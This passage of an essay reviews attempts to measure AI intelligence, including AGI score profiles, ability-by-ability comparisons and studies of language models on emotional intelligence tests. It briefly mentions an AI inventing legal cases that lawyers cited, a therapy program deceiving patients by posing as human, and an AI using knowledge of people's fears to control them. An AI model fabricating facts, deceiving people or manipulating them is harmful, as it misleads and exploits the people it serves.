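Mistakes in the scoring are a more likely explanation. Claude 3 Opus got higher grades than GPT-4 Turbo in all four abilities, but its reported IQ was 85 and GPT-4 Turbo's was 99. Every model supposedly matched the expected answer exactly on 100% of the knowledge questions. Yet in the paper's example, a response beginning "The capital of France is Paris" scores 0, because the expected answer was just "Paris". The printed grading instructions also award 1.0 for both correct and incorrect answers, which is presumably a misprint.

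Reddy claims as a "theorem" that the general factor in language models depends on training data, architecture, sensitivity to prompts and how models split up text, and that it has nothing in common with human *g*. Reddy offers no proof and simply stipulates what the AI general factor consists of, which a researcher would have to find out. Reddy also calculates that the chance of eight models all getting perfect knowledge scores is about 1 in 10^120. This assumes that each model had a 50% chance of answering each question correctly, but models that know the capital of France will all get that question right.

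### Ten abilities and one score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known attempt to score AI with the CHC model. It defines AGI as AI that at least matches a well-educated adult in the breadth and strength of its cognitive abilities. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues adapted ten broad abilities from the model, chose tasks to test each one, and weighted the abilities equally. A system that scores 100% counts as an AGI.

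| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Both models scored zero for storing long-term memories because they could not, for example, recall a grocery list from an earlier conversation. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics but none for judging music, which here includes identifying the higher of two notes.

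This profile comes from a hierarchical model, which usually has *g* at the top, but Hendrycks and colleagues use its broad abilities as a list of separate requirements, much as a follower of Gardner might. Nobody has shown that the abilities of AI models divide in the same way, and Ilić and Gignac's attempt to find four of the CHC abilities in language models failed.

The lack of human-like correlations also makes the weights matter much more. If ten abilities all correlated at 0.5 in people and varied equally, a person's average on any four of them would correlate at 0.94 with their average on all ten, so the choice of abilities would make little difference to how people ranked. But GPT-5 scored 90% on the first four abilities in the table and 35% on the other six. With suitable weights, its total could be anything from 0% to 100%.

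GPT-5's lead over GPT-4 is more secure, because it scored at least as high in every ability.

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that under equal weighting a system with no long-term memory could still earn 9 points for speed, and doubts that such a system would be generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) also criticizes the simple average. Hendrycks and colleagues' own comparison supports this criticism. They say that a mind, like an engine, "is ultimately constrained by its weakest components", but an average lets strong components make up for weak ones. If they had multiplied the ten scores instead of averaging them, GPT-5 would have scored zero.

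*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also draws on the CHC model but uses very different weights, with half of its score for generality coming from sensing and movement. A system without a body could score only 50%, even if it were perfect at everything else.

Hendrycks and colleagues admit that other weights would be reasonable and that the total score could mislead, and they recommend reporting the whole profile of scores. A companion article, AI Frontiers' *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, nevertheless describes GPT-5 as "roughly halfway to AGI". The second half could be far harder or far easier than the first.

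It is also unclear how an ordinary adult would score. Full marks represent someone who has mastered every area tested, and the sample questions include one on calculus and one about Iran's Guardian Council. Many well-educated people would lose points on both. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) praises the approach for specifying whom it compares AI with and for drawing on a century of test construction. But the paper criticizes the definition for leaving unclear whether a system must act on its own initiative or only when prompted.

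The scores are now old and a poor guide to what current systems can do. In August 2026 the project's website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and in November *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) still used the 2025 figures.

### Comparing people and AI ability by ability

Google DeepMind has proposed scoring AI systems on each ability separately, without a total score. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier efforts, including the one by Hendrycks and colleagues, did not cover the full breadth of human cognition and lacked robust comparisons with people. They want to give people and AI systems the same unpublished tasks, with the same instructions and tools. The people would be a representative sample of adults with at least the equivalent of a high school education. Each score would be the percentage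 of people the system outperforms on that ability.

Their list also has ten abilities, but not the same ten. It includes attention, learning, social cognition and metacognition, which is the ability to monitor and control one's own thinking. It omits speed because speed depends partly on hardware and network connections. Hendrycks and colleagues give speed a tenth of their total. Both groups of experts started from research on human cognition, but they disagree about what to measure, even before anyone chooses weights.

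Burnell and colleagues say a system above the human median in all ten abilities would probably do well in many real situations. But most people could still beat such a system in at least one ability. If the abilities correlated at 0.5 across people, 10 out of 11 people would beat a system exactly at the median in at least one. If a system were at the 99th percentile in all ten, only 1% of people would beat it in each ability, so at most 10% could beat it in at least one, however the abilities were correlated.

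Researchers using this method must also decide what counts as the system. Burnell and colleagues prefer to test a model together with its built-in tools, since people will use it that way. But if the system can search the internet, a question about a historical event no longer tests memory. Giving people internet access too makes the comparison fairer, but the question then compares how well people and AI search.

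So far this is a plan. The paper's profiles are of hypothetical systems, and according to the paper, good tests of attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition are largely missing. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced the project and launched a public competition to build the evaluations.

### Tests made for AI

Sühr and colleagues think researchers should stop giving AI human tests and develop new ones based on how AI systems differ from each other. Some human traits, such as anxiety, might be meaningless for AI, while some AI traits might have no human equivalent. Researchers would have an advantage over psychologists, because they can change a model's training data or the order of the answers and see what happens to its score.

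The researchers admit that such tests have unsolved problems. Psychologists calibrate a test on a representative sample, but nobody knows what a representative sample of AI models would be. One public leaderboard lists about 4,500 models, many of them variants of a few originals. A sample could also be out of date before testing is finished.

Scores on tests made for AI can also depend on the testing conditions. Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzles are meant to be unlike anything a system has seen, and the latest version places the system in an interactive environment without telling it the rules or the goal. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on this version, but only with a special test setup. Burnell and colleagues' question about tools applies here too, because the score may belong to the model plus the setup rather than to the model alone.

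One reply to Sühr and colleagues is that benchmarks work well enough without measuring any human trait. Moritz Hardt argues that benchmarks drive progress because models often keep the same ranking on new questions, even when their scores change. Sühr and colleagues accept this argument for models trained on the same data, but they do not think it extends to comparisons with people, who learned what they know in a completely different way.

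I would limit their argument differently. Invariance matters when someone uses a score to draw conclusions about other tasks.

 

A model that finds more software flaws than any security expert is better at finding them, whether or not its intelligence is anything like a human's. But passing a bar exam does not show that a model would make a good lawyer, even if it might show this about a person. Sühr and colleagues mention three lawyers whom a judge penalized for citing cases that an AI had made up. Few people who pass the exam would invent a case, so examiners have had little reason to test for it.

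The same problem affects claims of dominance, which need a fair comparison within each ability. A machine that beats everyone on one memory test has not necessarily surpassed people in memory.

### Low scores and missing intelligences

Doubts about validity apply to low scores as much as to high ones. A researcher who gave GPT-5 only the picture version of the box task might have concluded that it had poor working memory, when its main difficulty was with the pictures. GPT-5's zero for judging music could likewise reflect either a lack of musical ability or a weakness in handling sound. Gardner and his coauthors credited AI with musical intelligence for recognizing pieces and composing new ones, which are quite different skills from judging music.

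Gardner's case for "intelligence-fair" tests of children also applies to machines. A program that fails a test designed for human eyes, ears and hands may still have the ability being tested. The claim that AI lacks interpersonal or bodily intelligence therefore requires a test that is valid for AI, as does the claim that it has an IQ of 136. Gardner's intelligences have no standard tests even for people, so claims that a machine lacks one are currently based on less measurement than the IQ scores are.

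## Emotional intelligence in people and in AI systems

Unlike Gardner's personal intelligences, emotional intelligence has several published ability tests, some of which have been given to AI systems. Researchers can therefore check the popular belief that machines will always lack emotional intelligence.

### The claim of a lasting human advantage

Daniel Goleman, who popularized the idea of emotional intelligence, expects people to keep an advantage over AI. In a July 2025 column for the consulting firm Korn Ferry, Goleman (2025) wrote that AI's biggest limitation is "its lack of emotions". He argued that AI cannot reproduce the "social brain", the circuits through which two people in conversation pick up each other's moods. He concluded that AI cannot replace leaders or other people whose work depends on trust and caring.

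Others have since said much the same. *AI and EI* (2026), a column reposted by QOSHE, accepts that AI can define emotional intelligence but denies that it has any. Harvard Online's *The Human Edge in the AI Race* (2026) says AI researchers think emotional intelligence remains "stubbornly hard to automate".

Business leaders often seem to agree, but many of their remarks are about other things, such as which skills people should have. Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase, advised graduates worried about AI to "have E.Q." and empathy (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Jamie Dimon tells Gen Z to ‘learn how to think’*). Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that a leader with IQ but no EQ is wasting the IQ (Rogelberg, 2025, *Satya Nadella called IQ without emotional intelligence a ‘waste’*). Both remarks would make sense even if machines had the same skills.

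Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that people wouldn't want a robot nurse because of the human empathy involved in care. His remark concerns what patients want rather than what a robot could do. *Top Google exec says AI will rival humans in just 5 years* (Burleigh, 2025) also quotes him as saying that his company is on track to possibly build AGI within five to ten years.

A machine might be bad at recognizing and managing emotions. It might be good at both without feeling anything, or patients might not want it at their bedside even if it is good at both. Testing each possibility requires different evidence, and only the first would be a limit on what the machine can do.

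### From Salovey and Mayer to Goleman

The psychologists Peter Salovey and John Mayer gave emotional intelligence its scientific meaning in a 1990 article, defining it as the ability to keep track of one's own and other people's feelings, tell them apart, and use this information to guide thought and action. Mayer and Salovey later divided the ability into four branches: perceiving emotions, using them to help thinking, understanding them, and managing them. For example, a manager might notice that a colleague's smile is forced (perceiving), work out that a canceled project is the reason (understanding), and wait a day before discussing the next one (managing).

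Goleman's 1995 bestseller, *Emotional Intelligence: Why It Can Matter More Than IQ*, widened the idea to include persistence, self-control and motivation. Gardner and colleagues credit Goleman with breaking the dominance of the single-IQ view. They add that people now write to Gardner nearly every week to suggest more intelligences, such as humor.

The wider definition makes the claim about machines harder to assess because it includes persistence as well as skills such as recognizing that someone is disappointed. A test of that skill can have better and worse answers. Persistence is closer to a personality trait, and a program can keep trying without understanding anyone's feelings.

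### Questionnaires and ability tests

Researchers measure emotional intelligence in two ways. On a self-report questionnaire, people rate how much they agree with statements such as "I usually know why I am upset". Psychologists call the result trait emotional intelligence. On an ability test, people solve problems about emotions and get a score for their answers.

*The shared variance amongst the measures of individual differences and trait EI* collects correlations from published meta-analyses. The two kinds of measure correlate at only 0.26 and relate differently to other traits.

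| Trait | Ability tests | Self-report questionnaires |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive ability | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Neuroticism (proneness to worry and low mood) | −0.11 | −0.68 |
| Extraversion | 0.06 | 0.56 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.11 | 0.47 |
| Creativity | 0.08 | 0.35 |
| Narcissism | −0.16 | 0.18 |

People who describe themselves as emotionally intelligent tend to be calm, outgoing and conscientious, but are hardly more likely than others to do well on IQ tests. They are also slightly more narcissistic, which is a good reason not to treat self-report questionnaires as tests of skill.

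The same article proposes that self-reported emotional intelligence is close to the core of personality. In a model with one factor behind twelve traits, emotional intelligence had a loading of 0.96 on that factor. But the model fit the data badly until the researchers allowed 33 of the 66 pairs of traits to correlate beyond what the factor explained.

The difference between the two kinds of measure is important for AI. A chatbot can describe itself as empathetic without having the skill, so only ability tests can provide evidence of it.

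### Scoring answers about feelings

The best-known ability test is the Mayer-Salovey-Caruso Emotional Intelligence Test (MSCEIT), released in 2002. In one type of question, people look at a photograph of a face and rate how strongly it expresses emotions such as sadness or happiness. The photograph doesn't determine a right answer, so the test's makers used other people's answers as the standard.

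Under consensus scoring, an answer's score is the proportion of a large sample who gave the same answer. Suppose 60% of the sample rated the sadness in a photographed face at 4 out of 5 and 10% rated it at 5. An answer of 4 then scores 0.60 and an answer of 5 scores 0.10, even if the person in the photograph was extremely sad. Expert scoring instead compares answers with those of 21 emotion researchers. The two methods give similar results, which suggests that experts and the public see emotions in much the same way, but this agreement does not show that either group is right.

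Consensus scoring makes the test unsuitable for finding superhuman ability. The highest score goes to someone who chooses the most popular answer every time, so a person or machine that noticed an emotion most people miss would lose points for it. Language models may also have an unfair advantage in picking the popular answer, because developers first train them to predict what people write.

Some newer tests define correct answers by psychological theory instead, such as the theory that people feel relief when something unpleasant stops. This scoring at least allows for most people being wrong, but a machine can at best match the theory. A better test of superhuman skill would compare predictions with what happened, for instance by asking the person in the photograph what they had felt or checking whether an apology ended a quarrel.

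### Relation to intelligence and job performance

*Emotional Intelligence Is A Second-Stratum Factor Of Intelligence* (MacCann, Joseph and colleagues, 2014) analyzed 21 measures from 688 college students. Fifteen covered five established broad abilities, such as fluid reasoning and visual processing, and six covered perceiving, understanding and managing emotions. A hierarchical model with emotional intelligence as a sixth broad ability fit the scores adequately, and emotional intelligence had a loading of 0.80 on the general factor. The researchers suggested adding it to the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model at the same level as fluid reasoning.

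A loading of 0.80 is consistent with the correlation of only 0.25 between ability tests and cognitive ability, because the loading relates two factors after the model has removed whatever is specific to each test. If an emotion test has a loading of 0.5 on the emotional factor and an IQ test has a loading of 0.7 on the general factor, the two tests should correlate at 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.7, or 0.28.

The results give some support to both sides of the dispute over multiple intelligences. IQ is a poor predictor of scores on an emotion test, since a correlation of 0.25 accounts for only about 6% of the variation. But emotional ability is not independent of other abilities, and the part that tests can measure most consistently seems fairly closely related to them. A model of eight correlated factors without a general factor also fit the students' scores adequately, so this evidence doesn't rule out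 Horn's view either.

Popular interest in emotional intelligence has mostly been about success at work. In a 2010 meta-analysis, Dana Joseph and Daniel Newman found that scores on ability tests were inconsistently related to job performance. People with higher scores did better in jobs with high emotional demands, such as dealing with customers, but somewhat worse in jobs without them. Self-report questionnaires seemed to predict performance better, and they improved on predictions from cognitive ability and personality alone.

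In 2015, Joseph, Newman and colleagues reported that the questionnaires added almost nothing once the researchers controlled for a longer list of traits, including people's confidence in their own abilities. The questionnaires had apparently worked because they combined several useful traits that psychologists could already measure. This research gives little support to the idea that emotional intelligence matters more than IQ at work, although it suggests that emotional skill is useful where a job requires it.

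### Language models on ability tests

The most thorough comparison of people and AI on ability tests is by Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025), in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*. In December 2024 and January 2025, they gave five tests to six models, ten times each, with the original instructions. In a typical question, an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the test-taker chooses whether Alfonso most likely feels joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness.

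The models answered 81% of the questions correctly on average, compared with 56% for the people in the tests' original validation studies. The last column below shows the models' lead divided by the standard deviation of the human scores.

| Test | Task | People | Models | Lead in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STEM | Choose the most effective action for someone in a bad situation | 52% | 78% | 3.7 |
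| STEU | Choose the emotion someone most likely feels, or its likely cause | 60% | 78% | 1.4 |
| GEMOK-Blends | Identify two emotions from a longer story | 67% | 85% | 1.0 |
| GECo Regulation | Choose two thoughts one would have in an upsetting situation at work | 56% | 86% | 2.7 |
| GECo Management | Choose what one would do about someone else's emotions at work | 45% | 75% | 1.7 |

All six models beat the human average on every test. Their overall averages ranged from 76% for Gemini 1.5 Flash to 84% for ChatGPT-o1 and DeepSeek V3.

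The two largest leads in percentage points, 30 points each, are on the GECo tests, which ask people what they would think or do. This wording probably puts honest people at a disadvantage. On the Regulation test, people choose two of four thoughts, two of which are helpful and two harmful, and choosing one of each earns half a point. The human average of 56% is barely above the 50% expected from guessing. Most adults surely know that it is unhelpful to decide that one's boss is always unfair, but many would think it anyway, so a model's higher score may not reflect greater knowledge of emotions.

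The other three tests are about a character in a story, so they do not have this problem. The models still led on them by 18 to 26 points.

The models had probably not learned to answer simply by seeing the answer keys. The questions for those three tests are available online, so the models could have memorized the answers, but the GECo questions are under copyright, and the models averaged about 80% on both groups of tests.

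The human averages may also be too low. In a later part of the research, 467 people recruited online took the same tests, including short versions of two, and averaged 62%. They scored 69% on the short version of the STEM, whereas the original sample of 112 Australian undergraduates scored 52% on the full test. The short versions use different selections of questions, so the comparison is rough, but the models' true lead over ordinary adults may be closer to 20 points than 25.

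Beating the human average is also much easier than beating everyone. The models' results on GEMOK-Blends were good but not superhuman. They scored one standard deviation above the human average, so about one person in six would outscore the average model if human scores were normally distributed. However, developers have since released much stronger models.

It is less clear whether the tests measure the same thing in models as in people, a problem known as measurement invariance. Questions that people found easy tended to be easy for the models, with a correlation of 0.46, which suggests that both respond to some of the same clues. The tests are not very precise even for people. Four of the five scored below 0.6 on Cronbach's alpha, an index from 0 to 1 of how consistently a test's questions rank people. Researchers usually want at least 0.7.

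### Writing new questions

Schlegel and colleagues also had ChatGPT-4 write a new version of each test, with new scenarios and an answer key. This is harder than choosing answers, since the writer must invent a situation that would cause a particular emotion, along with plausible wrong answers. To check for copying, the researchers had 434 people rate how similar the new scenarios were to the old ones. Of the 105 new scenarios, 88% did not closely resemble any original.

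The 467 people who took both versions averaged 62% on the originals and 63% on the new tests. Their scores on the two versions correlated at 0.46.

The averages were nearly equal, but scores on some individual tests differed widely between the new and original versions. People scored 93% on the new STEM, compared with 69% on the original, which suggests that many of the new questions were too easy to be useful. On the new GEMOK-Blends, they scored only 47%, compared with 68% on the original. Hardly anyone chose the answer ChatGPT-4 had marked as correct on some of its questions. Those questions may be difficult, or ChatGPT-4 may have marked the wrong answer. Schlegel and colleagues conclude that a model can write a useful first draft of a test, but people still have to try it out.

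### Other tests of social judgment

Other studies have also found that language models do well on written social problems. *Large language models can outperform humans in social situational judgments* (Mittelstädt, Maier and colleagues, 2024) compared five chatbots with 276 people on a test of how to behave in social situations. Three of the chatbots did significantly better than the people.

*The Emotional Intelligence of the GPT-4 Large Language Model* used written parts of the MSCEIT and found a more uneven profile. GPT-4 was well above the human average at understanding emotions, about average at managing them, and below average at using them to help thinking. The last result would make sense if lacking moods makes it harder to judge which mood suits which task. But it is weak evidence, because this branch of the test overlaps so much with the others that many researchers no longer treat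 it as a separate ability.

### Conversation, voices and faces

A written scenario includes most of the clues that matter and leaves out the rest. In a real conversation, a friend may say in a flat voice that everything is fine, change the subject, and mention the problem twenty minutes later. A listener has to notice the tone, remember the remark, and decide whether to ask about it.

Schlegel and colleagues did not use the part of the GECo that tests recognition of emotions from nonverbal cues. They cite 2018 research as showing that computers already recognized emotions from video, sound and text about as accurately as people. But such systems usually had one narrow purpose, and recognizing an angry face is only part of knowing how to respond to an angry person. Schlegel and colleagues also warn that most studies have used single prompts rather than long conversations, and that tests from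 Australia and Switzerland may give high scores to responses that would be inappropriate elsewhere.

Small changes to a problem have also exposed weaknesses that a standard test would miss. In 2023 the psychologist Tomer Ullman changed a puzzle about a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". In the usual version, someone who cannot see inside the bag will believe the label. Ullman made the bag transparent, but GPT-3.5 still predicted that a person looking at it would expect chocolate. Newer models have done better on puzzles about false beliefs, so this mistake is weak evidence about current systems, but it shows that a correct answer to the standard version does not prove understanding.

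Goleman's argument about the social brain concerns live interaction, so written tests cannot settle it. He describes rapport as full mutual attention, matching nonverbal behavior and the good feelings that result. As evidence that moods spread, he cites studies by Sigal Barsade in which teams caught their leader's bad mood and performed worse. These studies did not compare people with machines. Researchers could test his claim by having teams work with a human or an AI leader over a voice call, then comparing the teams' moods and results. If teams caught cheerfulness from an artificial voice as readily as from a person's, the AI's lack of feelings would not have prevented the effect.

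### Ratings of empathy

Another way to test emotional skill is to compare replies to people who need help. In 2023 John Ayers and colleagues took 195 medical questions that doctors had answered on an online forum and had ChatGPT answer them too. Without knowing which replies were ChatGPT's, health professionals rated 45% of its replies and fewer than 5% of the doctors' replies as empathetic or very empathetic.

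The difference is striking, but the comparison is not quite fair to the doctors. They were volunteers writing in their spare time, and their replies averaged 52 words, compared with 211 for ChatGPT. The raters were also not the patients, who might have preferred a quick answer to a warm one.

In a later study, Dariya Ovsyannikova, Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello and Michael Inzlicht (2025) compared AI replies with those of a stronger human group, which included trained crisis-line workers. Readers rated the AI replies as more compassionate, even when they knew which replies came from AI. These readers were also judging help offered to somebody else.

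People's beliefs about who wrote a reply still affect how they respond to it. Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak reported in 2024 that people who had described a personal situation felt more heard after reading an AI reply than after reading a human one, but felt less heard if they thought the reply came from AI. Matan Rubin and colleagues found a similar effect in nine studies with more than 6,000 people, reported in 2025. All participants received AI-generated replies, but they rated them as more empathic and supportive if they believed a human had written them.

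When the words are identical, the lower rating must reflect something readers want from a reply besides good writing, such as a sign that somebody chose to spend time on them. A sympathetic letter from a program doesn't give the evidence of caring that the same letter from a friend would.

### Correct answers without feelings

People who accept that machines do well on these tests can still say that machines feel nothing. In *Does Your Work AI Actually Think?*, Goleman (2026) distinguishes consciousness from output, writing that AI systems can simulate parts of intelligence but do not experience, intend or understand as people do. He grants that nobody can directly verify another being's experience, and that outward behavior would hardly reveal the difference.

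The claim that machines feel nothing differs from his earlier claim that AI could not do the work of leaders and others in caring roles. Test scores could be evidence against the earlier claim but not against this one, because a system might answer every question correctly whether or not it felt anything. For the same reason, this claim does not imply that machines will perform badly at any task.

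Psychologists distinguish cognitive empathy, which is understanding what someone feels, from affective empathy, which is feeling it with them. People can have one without much of the other. A doctor who has never lost a child can learn when bereaved parents are likely to find life hardest, and a swindler can recognize loneliness without feeling sorry for the victim. Schlegel and colleagues claim only that the models' answers are consistent with cognitive empathy.

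Shared feeling may help people learn to understand others, perhaps because remembering their own embarrassment makes it easier to recognize someone else's. A machine could need to learn this another way, and results on the written tests suggest that a huge amount of human writing is at least a partial substitute. If some emotional skill does require feelings, researchers can find it by looking for tasks that machines keep failing, such as judging when to stay silent with a grieving person.

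In *Is AI Eroding Your Emotional Intelligence?*, Goleman later described AI as increasingly able to do parts of a leader's work with other people. He worries that people's own skills will decline if they let AI interpret every difficult email. That worry is much like Sternberg's about creativity, and it makes sense only if AI does the task well enough for people to rely on it.

He also cites a survey of more than 12,000 examples of how people use generative AI, in which therapy and companionship were the most common use, at 11%. The examples came from social media, forums and published articles, so they do not represent all users, but they show that many people will accept emotional support from a machine.

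### What superintelligence requires

Understanding and managing emotions plausibly belongs among Bostrom's domains of interest, so a machine that was very bad at it would have a real gap, and merely matching the average person would not be enough for superintelligence. Current evidence suggests that language models already do better than the average person on written tests of this skill, but their ability in long, live conversations is less certain.

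Bostrom's definition concerns performance, so a machine could meet it without feeling anything. Whether the machine has feelings may still matter a great deal for how people should treat it and for whether a friendship with it is worth having. The definition also could not sensibly require that the performance come from a human. A widow may want to hear from someone who also misses her husband, and no improvement in a machine's skill would make it that person.

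But people's preferences can affect performance in some jobs. If patients recover more slowly because they know their therapist is a program, the program is a worse therapist for them, no matter how good its advice is. It might avoid this problem by pretending to be human, but that would mean deceiving the patients. Patients who didn't mind being treated by a program wouldn't recover more slowly for this reason, so the disadvantage depends on the patient as well as the program.

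A machine with these skills would be no less powerful for lacking feelings, and it might be less safe. Among people, scores on ability tests of emotional intelligence correlate at −0.31 with Machiavellianism, a tendency to manipulate others cynically, so people who score higher tend to be somewhat less manipulative. Nobody has shown that the same relation holds across AI systems, and a system could use an accurate understanding of someone's fears to comfort or control them.
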